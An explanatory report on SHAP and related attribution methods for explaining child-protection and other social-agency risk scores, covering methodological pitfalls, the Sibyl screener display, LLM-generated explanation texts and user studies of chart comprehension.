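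For the second purpose, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to rely on only one gene from a group of correlated genes. Conditional attributions spread credit across the group and identified more of the 40 genes. But marginal attributions did about as well when they switched to a model that spread its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

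Chen and colleagues also show how the conditional version can reveal a hidden proxy. They predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index. The conditional version still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, because it is correlated with factors the model did use. They concede that a simple check of correlations could also find such proxies.

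This reply answers the charge that SHAP is incoherent, but it leaves an agency with more than one purpose. A screener who wants to know what the model used needs marginal attributions. If the agency then cites the zero for ethnicity on the screener's display as evidence of fairness, it is using those attributions for a question they can't answer. (The choice may matter less to decisions: none of the eight versions that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested made fraud reviewers more accurate.)

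### Choosing the comparison population

Attributions also depend on which cases the agency uses for comparison. In every row below, the benefits model gives the invented family a score of 30%, and the attributions are marginal SHAP values.

| Comparison population | Baseline | Attribution for benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Families without benefits | 10% | +20 |
| Everyone, half of whom receive benefits | 20% | +10 |
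| Reported families, 80% of whom receive benefits | 26% | +4 |
| Families with benefits | 30% | 0 |

The choice of comparison group can change an attribution's sign. In the Colorado tool, two past referrals counted as lowering a child's risk because the average reported child had more. If the comparison group were all children in the county, most of whom have presumably never been reported, the same two referrals would count as raising the child's risk.

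The right comparison population depends on the reader. A screener deciding which reports to investigate is choosing among reported children, so it makes sense to compare a child with them. A parent who asks why the agency singled out their family may be thinking of families in general. Sarpong and Commey also describe a version of SHAP that replaces omitted features with values from a single reference case instead of averaging over a population. This version explains why a family's score differs from that of one other family, real or invented.

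### One fact, many factors

Many models can't use a category such as occupation directly, so developers split it into several yes-or-no factors. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of smoking recorded as two factors, "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". A chart might then list the same reason for a non-smoker's low risk of lung cancer twice, once for each factor. SHAP might instead give all the credit to one factor and none to the other.

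Splitting an important fact into several factors can push it off a short list. If 15 occupation factors each add 0.4 points, occupation adds 6 points in all, but a single factor worth 1 point would rank above each of them. Hwang and colleagues address this by adding up the parts. This is sensible, though the total may differ from what the fact would have received as one factor, as the duplicated infancy entry shows.

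Grouping a factor's values differently can also change its attribution. Hwang and colleagues used US census data from Virginia to predict people's incomes and whether they had public health insurance. For one person, putting ages into 12 bands moved age from first to fifth in importance. The largest shifts were around 20 places, which was possible only because splitting categories had turned the income data's eight factors into many more. In the insurance data, merging white and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. An agency or vendor could hide a model's use of race from an auditor in this way.

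Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found smaller effects on rankings. Patel trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then replaced their exact ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten bands without changing the model. For 120 people, Patel compared the resulting changes in attributions with the random variation from running SHAP again on the same data.

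Age's attribution changed by more than random variation in all six banding schemes. Depending on the scheme, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in age's attribution but no change in their predicted income class. The order of the factors barely changed, and the top three were typically the same. Someone who saw only a short list of the top factors might therefore miss the difference, which would be visible in a bar chart of the attributions.

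Patel does not blame SHAP alone for these changes. One scheme replaced every age from 44 to 90 with 67, so the model scored a 45-year-old as a 67-year-old, and SHAP explained the output for that altered age.

### What an attribution can't tell us about the model

Better records and a carefully chosen population don't remove every problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that an attribution alone may give no information about what happens when a factor changes slightly.

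The theorem starts with any case, factor and comparison population, and any pattern for how the score responds as the factor moves within a small range around its current value. For every possible attribution, some model follows that pattern and gives the factor exactly that attribution. This holds if the population includes people just outside the range and the type of model is flexible enough to follow the chosen pattern inside the range and vary freely outside it. Neural networks are usually flexible enough.

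The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties, and SHAP has both. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of functions that each use a single factor, each factor's attribution must depend only on that factor's function.

Suppose two models use only age, and both give a 30% risk to every parent aged 25 to 35, who make up half the population. If the first model gives other parents an average risk of 10%, its baseline is 20% and a 30-year-old's age gets +10 points. If the second gives them an average of 50%, its baseline is 40% and the same age gets −10 points. In both models, making the parent up to five years older or younger leaves the score unchanged. The attributions differ only because the models score other parents differently.

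Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can be no more reliable than guessing for judging whether raising a factor would raise or lower a score. If a rule for reading attributions has at least a 70% chance of being right for every model where the score would rise, then there is some model where the score would fall and the rule has at most a 30% chance of being right. Guessing "rise" 70% of the time, without looking at the attributions, would match those odds.

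This result describes the worst case, and SHAP may do much better on a particular agency's model. The result doesn't apply to linear models, because dividing a factor's attribution by the distance of its value from the average gives the coefficient. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none from social agencies, SHAP performed close to chance in almost all their tests. LIME and other simpler methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

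The proposed remedy is to change the input and rerun the model, many times if necessary. For a question about one factor in one case, this can be as simple as rerunning the tool without a family member, as some Allegheny screeners did.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a different definition of importance. It calls a factor relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of facts that guarantees the model's output, whatever the other facts are. Huang and Marques-Silva found models in which SHAP gives zero to a relevant factor and a larger attribution to an irrelevant one. Their original results cover only yes-or-no factors with every combination equally likely, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar examples with continuous factors and outputs.

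One example uses a model with two yes-or-no factors. With its outputs rescaled to percentages, the model gives 30% whenever the first factor is present, 40% if only the second is present, and 0% if neither is. All four combinations are equally common, so the baseline is 25%.

One case has both factors present and a score of 30%. The first factor raises the expected risk from 25% to 30% if it is added first, but lowers it from 35% to 30% if it is added second. Its attribution is the average of +5 and −5 points, which is zero. The second factor adds 10 points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its attribution is 5 points. Yet removing the second factor would leave the score at 30%, while removing the first would raise it to 40%. The factors are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same attributions.

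One objection is that relevance and attribution measure different things, and SHAP was never presented as a measure of relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that a method shouldn't give zero to a critically important factor. This mostly restates the disagreement, since the zero is a correct average of two opposite effects. The response is stronger as a warning about charts, because a caseworker who sees no bar for a factor will probably conclude that it didn't matter.

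*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the choice of v(S) rather than to Shapley's formula. It proposes setting v(S) to 1 if the known facts guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In the two-factor example, the first factor then gets 1 and the second gets 0, as their relevance suggests.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the factor rankings from this method with SHAP's on 11 datasets and concluded that there was essentially no correlation. Their figures are more mixed, with average overlap ranging from zero on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers, where 1 is a perfect match. The method also can't produce negative attributions, because knowing more facts can never undo a guarantee. A chart therefore couldn't show which factors lowered a score, which agencies may want to see.

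### When SHAP and LIME disagree

Analysts often run more than one attribution method, and the results can conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had encountered such conflicts. Most said two methods disagreed if they named different top factors, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all said the raw numbers weren't comparable between methods.

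Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including KernelSHAP and LIME, on several kinds of data. For a neural network trained on the criminal histories and risk classifications of 4,937 defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On photographs, however, SHAP and LIME produced very similar rankings when both worked with the same image regions.

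SHAP and LIME can give the same feature opposite signs even when both describe the model correctly. In the linear model from the previous section, SHAP gives past referrals a value of −0.45 for a child with two, because two is below average. LIME can report the slope near the case, as it did in Patel's experiment, and the slope is positive because another referral would raise the score. Charts from the two methods would then show past referrals pointing in opposite directions.

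Some disagreement between attributions comes from random sampling. KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so each can give different attributions for the same score when an analyst runs it twice. In Patel's experiment, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP. Changing the age bands altered LIME's attribution for age by more than this variation between runs in only two of the six banding schemes.

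Practitioners seem to have no settled way to deal with these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the defendant model to about two dozen practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When KernelSHAP was one of the conflicting methods, they chose it two-thirds of the time. They had no correct answer to check against, so this preference may reflect KernelSHAP's reputation more than its accuracy.

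When two methods attribute the same score differently, an agency can look for the cause by checking whether both explain the same output, such as a probability or log-odds, use the same comparison population, and group facts in the same way. It can also run each method twice to see how much its attributions vary.

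## How a SHAP display was designed for child-protection screeners

Screeners have only a few minutes for each report, so an attribution is useful to them only if they can read it quickly. Zytek and colleagues spent about a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado on Sibyl, a display that shows SHAP attributions next to a county's risk score. They thank staff in Larimer County for feedback on the display in their acknowledgements.

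The 1-to-20 score came from the county's model of the risk of removal, which used 461 factors, such as the parents' ages and past court involvement. The model was a LASSO regression, a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks many weights to zero.

### What screeners needed

In December 2019 the researchers spent two days watching screeners work without the score. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each report, much of it weighing what screeners call risk factors against protective factors. For example, a child's very young age counts as a risk factor because infants are more vulnerable, while a mother's efforts to keep an aggressive partner away from her children count as a protective factor.

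The researchers then ran a simulated review. The 19 staff split into three teams, and each team made decisions on seven to nine real past referrals from the county. They had the usual information and the score, but no explanation of the score. Interviews afterwards revealed four problems. Staff didn't trust the score and tended to ignore it when they disagreed with it. They had no clear way to settle such disagreements, although one team did look again at a family's history because of a high score. They were unsure what the score meant, and one team said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score." They also worried that people might look only at the number and stop thinking critically.

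Screeners probably often disagree with the scores. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2019) reports that when developers scored old referrals for a related tool, they found that staff had screened out many of the highest-scoring children and screened in many of the lowest-scoring ones.

Zytek and colleagues ruled out some other problems they had found in a review of 55 papers. They decided that accountability wasn't an issue because people make the final decision, and that the predicted outcome was useful because the developers had designed the model to be relevant. These are assumptions more than findings, and the teams' confusion about the score is a reason to doubt that the predicted outcome was useful.

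### Five ways to explain the score

Staff were confident they would want to know why the model gave a particular score. The researchers mocked up five pages of explanation and asked for comments, then tested four of them in user studies with screeners and non-experts. The last two columns show how often each group called a page helpful.

| Page | What it shows | Staff comments on the mock-up | Screeners (73 case reviews) | Non-experts (75 case reviews) |
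|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | SHAP attributions for this case | The most useful page | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| What-if page | The score if some factors were different | Easy to mistake for advice; better for supervisors | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Similar cases | What happened to past children with similar records | Could bias decisions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Overall factor importance | How much the model relies on each factor in general | Too much for live use; suited to training | 0% | 0% |
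| Factor distributions | Past cases with the same score, and how many ended in removal | Too much for live use; suited to training | 20.5% | 8.0% |

The case details page is a table with one factor per row. A red bar pointing right means the factor raised the score, a blue bar pointing left means it lowered the score, and the length of the bar shows by how much. Because screeners normally list risk and protective factors side by side, the researchers added a view that splits the table the same way.

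On the what-if page, a user can change up to four factors and see the new score. A second table shows what the score would be if each yes-or-no factor were reversed. Staff feared colleagues would take these results as suggestions for action or as evidence of cause and effect, but thought supervisors could use the page to review decisions afterwards.

Staff objected most strongly to the similar cases page, which showed the referrals, investigations and removals of children in past cases on a timeline. Screeners said they were discouraged from basing decisions on cases that only look alike, since this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if the agency had removed a similar child, a team might be more willing to investigate the current child and so more likely to find grounds for removal.

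The method for finding similar cases was also crude because it gave all factors equal weight, so two children could match largely on factors the model ignored. County officials thought the page could help them investigate odd scores later, but the researchers left it out of the user studies.

### What the user studies found

Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience tested Sibyl first, followed by 13 of the county's screeners. Participants watched a short training video and then saw seven cases, each with a written allegation, a risk score and the explanation pages. For each case, they chose whether to screen in the report and answered questions about their confidence, their trust in the score and which pages had helped. Full completion would have produced 91 reviews by screeners and 84 by non-experts, but some participants did not finish all seven cases.

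Screeners clearly preferred the SHAP table, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The table opened by default and described the case being screened. The factor importance page described the model in general and was the same for every case, so it is not surprising that nobody called it helpful for a particular decision. Screeners with a few minutes per case may also have had no time for a second page.

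The MIT News article *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* reported that over 90% of screeners found the SHAP table useful and that it generally increased their trust. The first claim is slightly wrong because the study's figure, 91.8%, is a share of case reviews, not of screeners. The second goes beyond the evidence because every case in the study came with explanations, so there was no comparison with screeners who saw only the score.

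Non-experts reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of reviews, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert couldn't follow a case description and wrote that they would "completely defer to the model here". Another used a score to justify screening out a report without looking at the factors in detail. Studies that recruit online volunteers may therefore overestimate how much experienced staff would rely on a score.

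Zytek and colleagues also sorted 53 written comments from screeners on what had made them trust the model more or less. The most common reason for trusting it, given ten times, was that the score matched the screener's intuition. Three more comments mentioned an explanation that matched the screener's intuition. Such agreement is weak grounds for trust, because the model and the screener can both be wrong.

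Other favourable comments were about the SHAP table itself. Eight were general praise, eight mentioned particular factors, such as earlier placements, and five mentioned how many factors the table listed, for example "Very few risk factors". Counting bars is a poor way to read attributions, since one long bar can outweigh several short ones.

Screeners who had little trust in a score gave reasons that might be useful to an agency. Three said the model had missed a key fact, and two disagreed with the weight it gave some factors. One of these two thought leaving young, vulnerable children alone was still a concern despite the family's past involvement with the agency.

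One screener complained that the tool's information didn't match the referral. The study's design may have caused the mismatch. To protect families' privacy, the researchers changed the names in real allegations and paired the allegations with synthetic factor data, generated by a program to resemble the county's records. Because the data was synthetic, no case had a real outcome, so the study couldn't measure whether Sibyl improved decisions. All the results on trust and helpfulness are self-reports from a small group. One of Sibyl's four authors, Rhema Vaithianathan, also led the development of the risk model, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent.

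### Changes to the display

The most useful results are probably the screeners' complaints about wording and layout, which apply whether or not the scores were right. The first version of the table listed all the model's factors, including many with a weight at or near zero. The revised version shows the ten factors with the largest attributions by default, with a button for the full list.

Age caused a different problem because the model had one factor for age in years and separate yes-or-no factors for age bands such as "less than 1 year old". Suppose such a model adds 0.02 to the log-odds for each year of age and 0.8 for being under one, and the average reported child is eight, with one in ten under one. A newborn's age in years gets an attribution of 0.02 × (0 − 8), or −0.16, while the under-one band gets 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or +0.72. A screener would see the child's age listed as both protective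 and a risk.

Sibyl now combines related factors like these into one and adds up their attributions, which would give +0.56 here. With a linear model and marginal SHAP values, the sum exactly equals the combined factor's attribution. The example also shows that a linear model can confuse people even though its arithmetic is simple.

Yes-or-no factors were also hard to read. The table originally paired each description with "True" or "False", so a reader had to work out what "child has siblings: False" meant and then whether it raised or lowered the risk. The new version contains only true statements, such as "child does not have siblings".

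Users can sort the table to show either protective factors or risk factors first. The researchers suspected that this order could also affect decisions, because people give too much weight to whatever is most memorable, but they didn't test this.

The labels for the bars also changed. A screener could mistake a "positive" attribution for good news, although it raises the risk score. Sibyl avoids "positive" and "negative" and uses the screeners' own terms, "risk" and "protective". These terms make the table easier to scan, but Sibyl doesn't use them in quite the same way as screeners do. To a screener, a protective factor helps keep a child safe, whereas in Sibyl it is anything that lowers the score compared with the average reported child.

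One screener noticed the difference when the record lacked birth dates for two parents. The table showed this as "a significant blue bar which I can't imagine is protective". Zytek and colleagues don't explain the bar. Perhaps the agency had little previous contact with parents whose birth dates were missing, and removals were less common among such families. Lowering the score could then be correct, but the missing dates would not protect the child, and a screener who trusted the label would mistake them for a sign of safety.

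MIT News describes the opposite risk, that a screener who sees past referrals lowering a score might stop trusting a model that is working correctly. Clearer wording could help in both cases. For example, "fewer past referrals than the average reported child" explains a blue bar better than "protective factor: three past referrals".

### Which factors can be reworded

In a follow-up paper, *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) looked at the wording of factors more generally, drawing on projects in five fields, including the one with the Colorado screeners. They report that most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the factors, not from the model or the type of explanation. Developers had chosen the factors by hand and described them in ordinary English, but the descriptions included phrases like "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

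The paper distinguishes several qualities that people tend to group together as "interpretable". A readable factor contains no codes such as "M_miss_DOB", a database name for a mother's missing date of birth. A human-worded factor is phrased as staff would phrase it. A meaningful factor is one that staff have reason to connect with the outcome. "Parents missing date of birth" is readable, but screeners couldn't see how it related to risk.

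Some of these qualities are easy to add after training. Software can turn "gender is male: TRUE" back into "gender: male", although the researchers found that common programming libraries could split categories into yes-or-no factors but had no built-in way to reverse the process. Age bands work better when they follow stages of development, such as infant, toddler and teenager, than when they are equally wide. The researchers also suggest combining the counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into one total. This would shorten the list but hide which type of referral had affected the score, which some screeners might want to know.

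Better wording can't make a factor meaningful. Screeners were puzzled that the model used information about food aid, which seemed to them unrelated to risk. Food aid may be a proxy for poverty, and describing it more clearly would only make that easier to see. An agency that is uncomfortable with such a factor has to decide whether the model should use it. The paper's advice also rests on its authors' experience, and they didn't test whether reworded factors improved understanding or decisions.

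### Turning attributions into sentences

An agency could have a language model write a short account of the whole table instead of rewording each factor by hand. Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on predictions of house prices and school results. They gave the models each prediction's three largest attributions and rated 90 texts from each model on a scale where 0 meant a factual error and 2 meant no errors. GPT-4 averaged 1.79 and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.21.

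The researchers then showed 20 online volunteers both texts and bar charts. Twelve preferred the texts and four preferred the charts, although the researchers had picked the best-rated texts for the comparison. The volunteers also rated the texts higher for helping them know when to trust the algorithm, but the researchers did not test whether the volunteers could actually tell.

A fluent text can misreport the SHAP values it describes, so researchers needed a way to check its faithfulness to them. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write the texts and, in a separate step, to check each text against its SHAP values and mark it accurate or inaccurate. If a text failed, the software could show the ordinary chart instead.

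The grader matched human labels on 48 of 50 test texts, or 96%. This probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions on the same 50 texts until agreement reached at least 95%. It made clear mistakes on other material, marking down a correct sentence about a poisonous mushroom and rejecting every text in one set about computer files. It apparently rejected those texts because they used words like "larger" and it had no averages for comparison.

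With no sample texts to imitate, GPT-4o got full marks for accuracy, but its writing was stiff and long-winded. One handwritten sample made the style much better but lowered the accuracy grade to 82% of the maximum, and five samples lowered it to 78%. Adding samples that the grader had already approved raised the accuracy grade to 95% in the best combinations. None of the data came from a social agency.

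*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduced a more mechanical check. One language model writes a text about the four largest attributions. A second model reads the text without seeing the attributions and records each factor's rank, its value and whether the text describes it as raising or lowering the score. Ordinary code then compares these records with the SHAP table. Unlike a single grade, this comparison shows which detail is wrong.

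The check can't cover everything in the text, because language models often add reasons that aren't in the table. In one football example, a text might explain that fouls hurt a team's chance of an award because people dislike aggressive play, but SHAP doesn't provide that reason. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to judge these additions by the probability another language model assigned to them, but He and Martens (2026) got uninformative results from the same measure in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. A screener could easily mistake an invented reason for a finding of the risk model.

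He and Martens used the mechanical check to correct texts automatically. They started with 100 texts on subjects such as exam results, credit and strokes, choosing the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. Of these, 31 had at least one error. In the best setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the texts after receiving a list of errors, and only three still had errors. Setups that also asked for smoother writing left at least 25 texts with errors, partly because the style advice sometimes contradicted the SHAP table.

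Some errors arose because an attribution went against common sense. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the text described it as a disadvantage. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, call such a statement a plausible falsehood. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs and education to the people concerned. The models described the direction of an attribution correctly between 71% and 99% of the time, and the more expensive models did best. In 86% of the errors, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable prediction.

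These mistakes affected some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience. The text was therefore right about the direction of the most important factor for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding gender from the language model wouldn't solve this, because the error came from the years of experience. The two most accurate models showed no such gaps. The researchers checked 100 of the automatic readings by hand and found 94 completely correct.

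Some attributions in child-protection scores are likely to lead a language model to write plausible falsehoods. Given a blue bar, which means a factor lowered the score, for past referrals or missing birth dates, the model might describe that factor as a risk because most people would expect it to be one. The text would then sound more sensible than the SHAP table but be wrong about the score. No published study seems to have tested this with child-protection data. An agency would also have to give the language model details from a family's file, because attributions alone aren't enough to write a coherent account.

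Accurate text may still not help people judge a prediction. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested texts about forecasts of a household's electricity use, with two language models in place of human readers. Adding the text to the SHAP values didn't significantly improve the models' accuracy in any of five tasks. In one experiment, their average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the right text, and to 3.90 with a text about a different week, although the second rise narrowly missed statistical significance.

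The worst result came when the researchers corrupted the input data. The stand-in readers spotted only 15% of the unreliable forecasts with a text, compared with 30% without one. The texts described the corrupted attributions as if they made sense. Human screeners might react differently, but an agency could run the same test by including some deliberately wrong records in a trial.

### Whether any agency adopted such a display

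Sibyl had not yet been deployed in October 2021. MIT News reported that the researchers planned to deploy it, but first wanted to improve the display and measure its effect on decisions in real cases. There seems to be no published account of that study, or of any child-protection agency using Sibyl or a similar SHAP display for live screening.

The risk scores themselves did spread, and Allegheny County's 2024 research summary lists Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado among the places using them. But the screens in the Douglas County recordings gave no reasons for the scores. The software from *Explingo* is part of Pyreal, a free programming library, so an agency could generate written explanations of its own scores without waiting for Sibyl.

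## What people understand from attribution charts

Colorado's screeners called Sibyl's SHAP table helpful in nine out of ten case reviews, but nobody checked whether they had read it correctly. Researchers can measure comprehension by asking people to rate their own understanding, usually on a numbered scale, or by setting questions that have right answers. Easy questions involve reading a fact off the chart, such as which factor raised the score most. Someone who can do that can still fail at harder tasks, such as predicting the model's score for a new case or noticing a fault in the model, like a heavy reliance on sex or race.

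People's own ratings are a poor substitute for a test. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) gave the same volunteers both and found a correlation of only 0.33, which means the ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in test scores. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study with "placebic" explanations, which mostly restated facts that participants already knew from the instructions. It concludes that researchers shouldn't rely on ratings without an objective measure. Those participants knew little about machine learning or the subject, and some evidence suggests that ratings from subject experts are more informative.

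### Six charts of one biased model

Kaufman and colleagues recruited 818 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To compare six kinds of chart, they showed 438 of these participants one kind each. Two of the six were standard SHAP displays.

A waterfall plot has one bar for each factor, with the smallest attribution at the bottom. The lowest bar starts at the baseline, and each bar above it starts where the one below it ends. Red bars move the running total to the right and blue bars move it to the left, and the top bar ends at the model's output. For the invented family with a 34% risk, benefit receipt would move the total from 10% to 12.67%, infancy to 21.33%, and past referrals to 34%.

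A force plot shows the same numbers as a single horizontal bar. Factors that raised the output are red segments to the left of the output value, and those that lowered it are blue segments to the right. The largest attributions are closest to the output value. The family's bar would be entirely red, with past referrals next to the 34% mark and benefit receipt at the far end.

Kaufman and colleagues used the same attributions and the same order of factors in every chart, with SHAP's order as the default. The study therefore compared only layouts, so a good result for the LIME chart does not support LIME's way of calculating attributions.

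The charts explained a model that recommended whether to give people loans. The model used age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex, and in a test set it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each volunteer saw seven scenarios, including one that compared a man and a woman who matched on every other factor but got different decisions.

To test comprehension, the researchers asked whether the model would approve the loan, which factor mattered most and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no. Five questions on trust covered the model's accuracy, its training data and whether volunteers would let it make decisions about them or other people. Four questions covered bias, such as whether the model was fair and whether it used potentially discriminating factors. The table shows average total scores.

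| Chart | What it looks like | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars to the left and right, with a table of values | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Stacked bars leading from the baseline to the output | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | One bar with red and blue segments | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A table with coloured rows | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
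| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Graphs of the output as one factor changes | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People scored far higher on comprehension with the four charts that stated attributions directly than with the two that left people to infer them. Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions. Ceteris-paribus profiles are meant to show what would happen if a factor changed, and no question covered that.

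Volunteers read the two SHAP charts about equally well, but those who saw force plots perceived more bias and trusted the model less. The reported significance tests cover all six charts together, so this difference might be due to chance. If it is real, an agency could change how much people trust a score just by showing the same numbers in a different chart.

The volunteers' written comments point to two problems with SHAP's usual design. Some found it odd that red meant a factor in favour of a loan and blue a factor against. The same colours might suit a child-protection score, where a higher number is worse, but not a jobseeker's prospects score. The second problem is the baseline, which 52 volunteers named among the least helpful parts of a chart for understanding the model and only 16 named among the most helpful. Every attribution is measured from the baseline, so people who ignore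 it are likely to misread the bars.

### Did people trust the model less because they noticed its bias?

Volunteers who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues argue that better understanding made the bias against women more obvious, which reduced trust.

A mediation analysis split the link between comprehension and trust into a part that runs through perceived bias and a part that doesn't. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.63 points of trust through perceived bias for each extra point of comprehension. The direct link between comprehension and trust was 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

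These figures are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. All three measures came from the same questionnaire, and people who distrusted the model for other reasons could then have called it unfair, which would produce much the same results. The questions also overlap, since someone who thinks a model is unfair is unlikely to call it accurate. Self-interest also affected trust, as volunteers trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan.

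Three follow-up experiments provide better evidence. In each, the researchers changed one thing and compared two groups. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit attributions to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
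| Using a layout that made the same model's bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The experiments are good evidence that a chart's design can change trust, but weaker evidence that noticing bias is the reason. The fairer model also made different decisions, so more volunteers may have expected a loan from it. The layout that hid bias also showed extra graphs when people moved the mouse over a factor, and these might have raised trust by making the tool look thorough. Perceived bias probably explains part of the effect, but it's hard to say how much.

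The fall in trust is good for an agency, because this model wasn't trustworthy. A survey that measured only trust would have ranked ceteris-paribus profiles first, although people understood the model much less well with them than with either SHAP chart.

The volunteers also had an easier task than agency staff might have. Sex was one of only five factors, it was named on the chart, and bias against women is a familiar problem. A child-protection model may leave out ethnicity but use a proxy such as benefit receipt, so no factor name on the chart would alert staff to the bias. Names alone can also lead people to overestimate bias. Some volunteers called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were on the list.

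### Accurate information that made a discriminatory model look better

Extra information can raise trust without helping anyone judge a model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a deliberately terrible model. It predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam, which people must pass to practise law, and that everyone else would pass. Predicting a pass for everybody would have been right for 94.8% of candidates, so the model's 93.7% accuracy was worse than it sounds. Similarly, if 5% of children reported to a child-protection agency enter care, a tool that never flags anyone is 95% accurate.

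The researchers divided 83 Prolific volunteers into three groups. Each volunteer judged whether eight candidates would pass, with the model's prediction on screen.

- The first group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a few details about the model's origins, including the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed it.
- The second group (27 people) also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
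- The third group (28 people) saw all of this, plus graphs of how the candidate compared with others on each factor and short profiles of three similar candidates.

The information on the screens was all correct, but it was selected in a misleading way. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The graphs covered many factors, such as grades, that the model didn't use.

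People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their trust ratings averaged 25.3, higher than the first group's 16.8. The second group's average of 20.1 wasn't significantly different from either.

The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. The first group gave the model 3.9 out of 7 for racial fairness, and the other two groups gave it 4.8. Ratings for gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the first group mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more. Only three of the 83 volunteers showed a partial understanding of what drove the predictions, and none showed a full understanding.

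The researchers deliberately left SHAP attributions out of the experiment because they could have exposed the model. With the marginal version of SHAP, only race and gender would have had bars. The experiment is more relevant to the material an agency shows alongside a SHAP chart. Sibyl's pages on similar cases and factor distributions contained material similar to the third group's screen, though Sibyl's designers had other reasons for removing them or making them less prominent. With about 28 people in each group, the experiment can't show which of the additions caused the harm.

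### SHAP charts compared with a simpler method and with text

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, asked whether a simpler attribution method would be easier to understand than SHAP. They used QCancer, a model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from facts such as age, smoking and symptoms. The simpler method, Occlusion-1, changes one factor to a reference value and records how much the score changes. Some Allegheny screeners did something similar when they reran the tool without a family member.

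In one example, a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily had a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to indigestion. The six figures on the screen added up to 108 points, more than three times her risk, because each included effects that depended on the other factors.

The researchers tested 94 Prolific volunteers and 69 medical students at British universities. Each person read about four fictional patients, two with a SHAP bar chart and two with Occlusion-1 in one format, either a bar chart or a list of sentences. SHAP had no sentence version because the researchers couldn't see how to describe its averaging in words that were both accurate and easy to follow.

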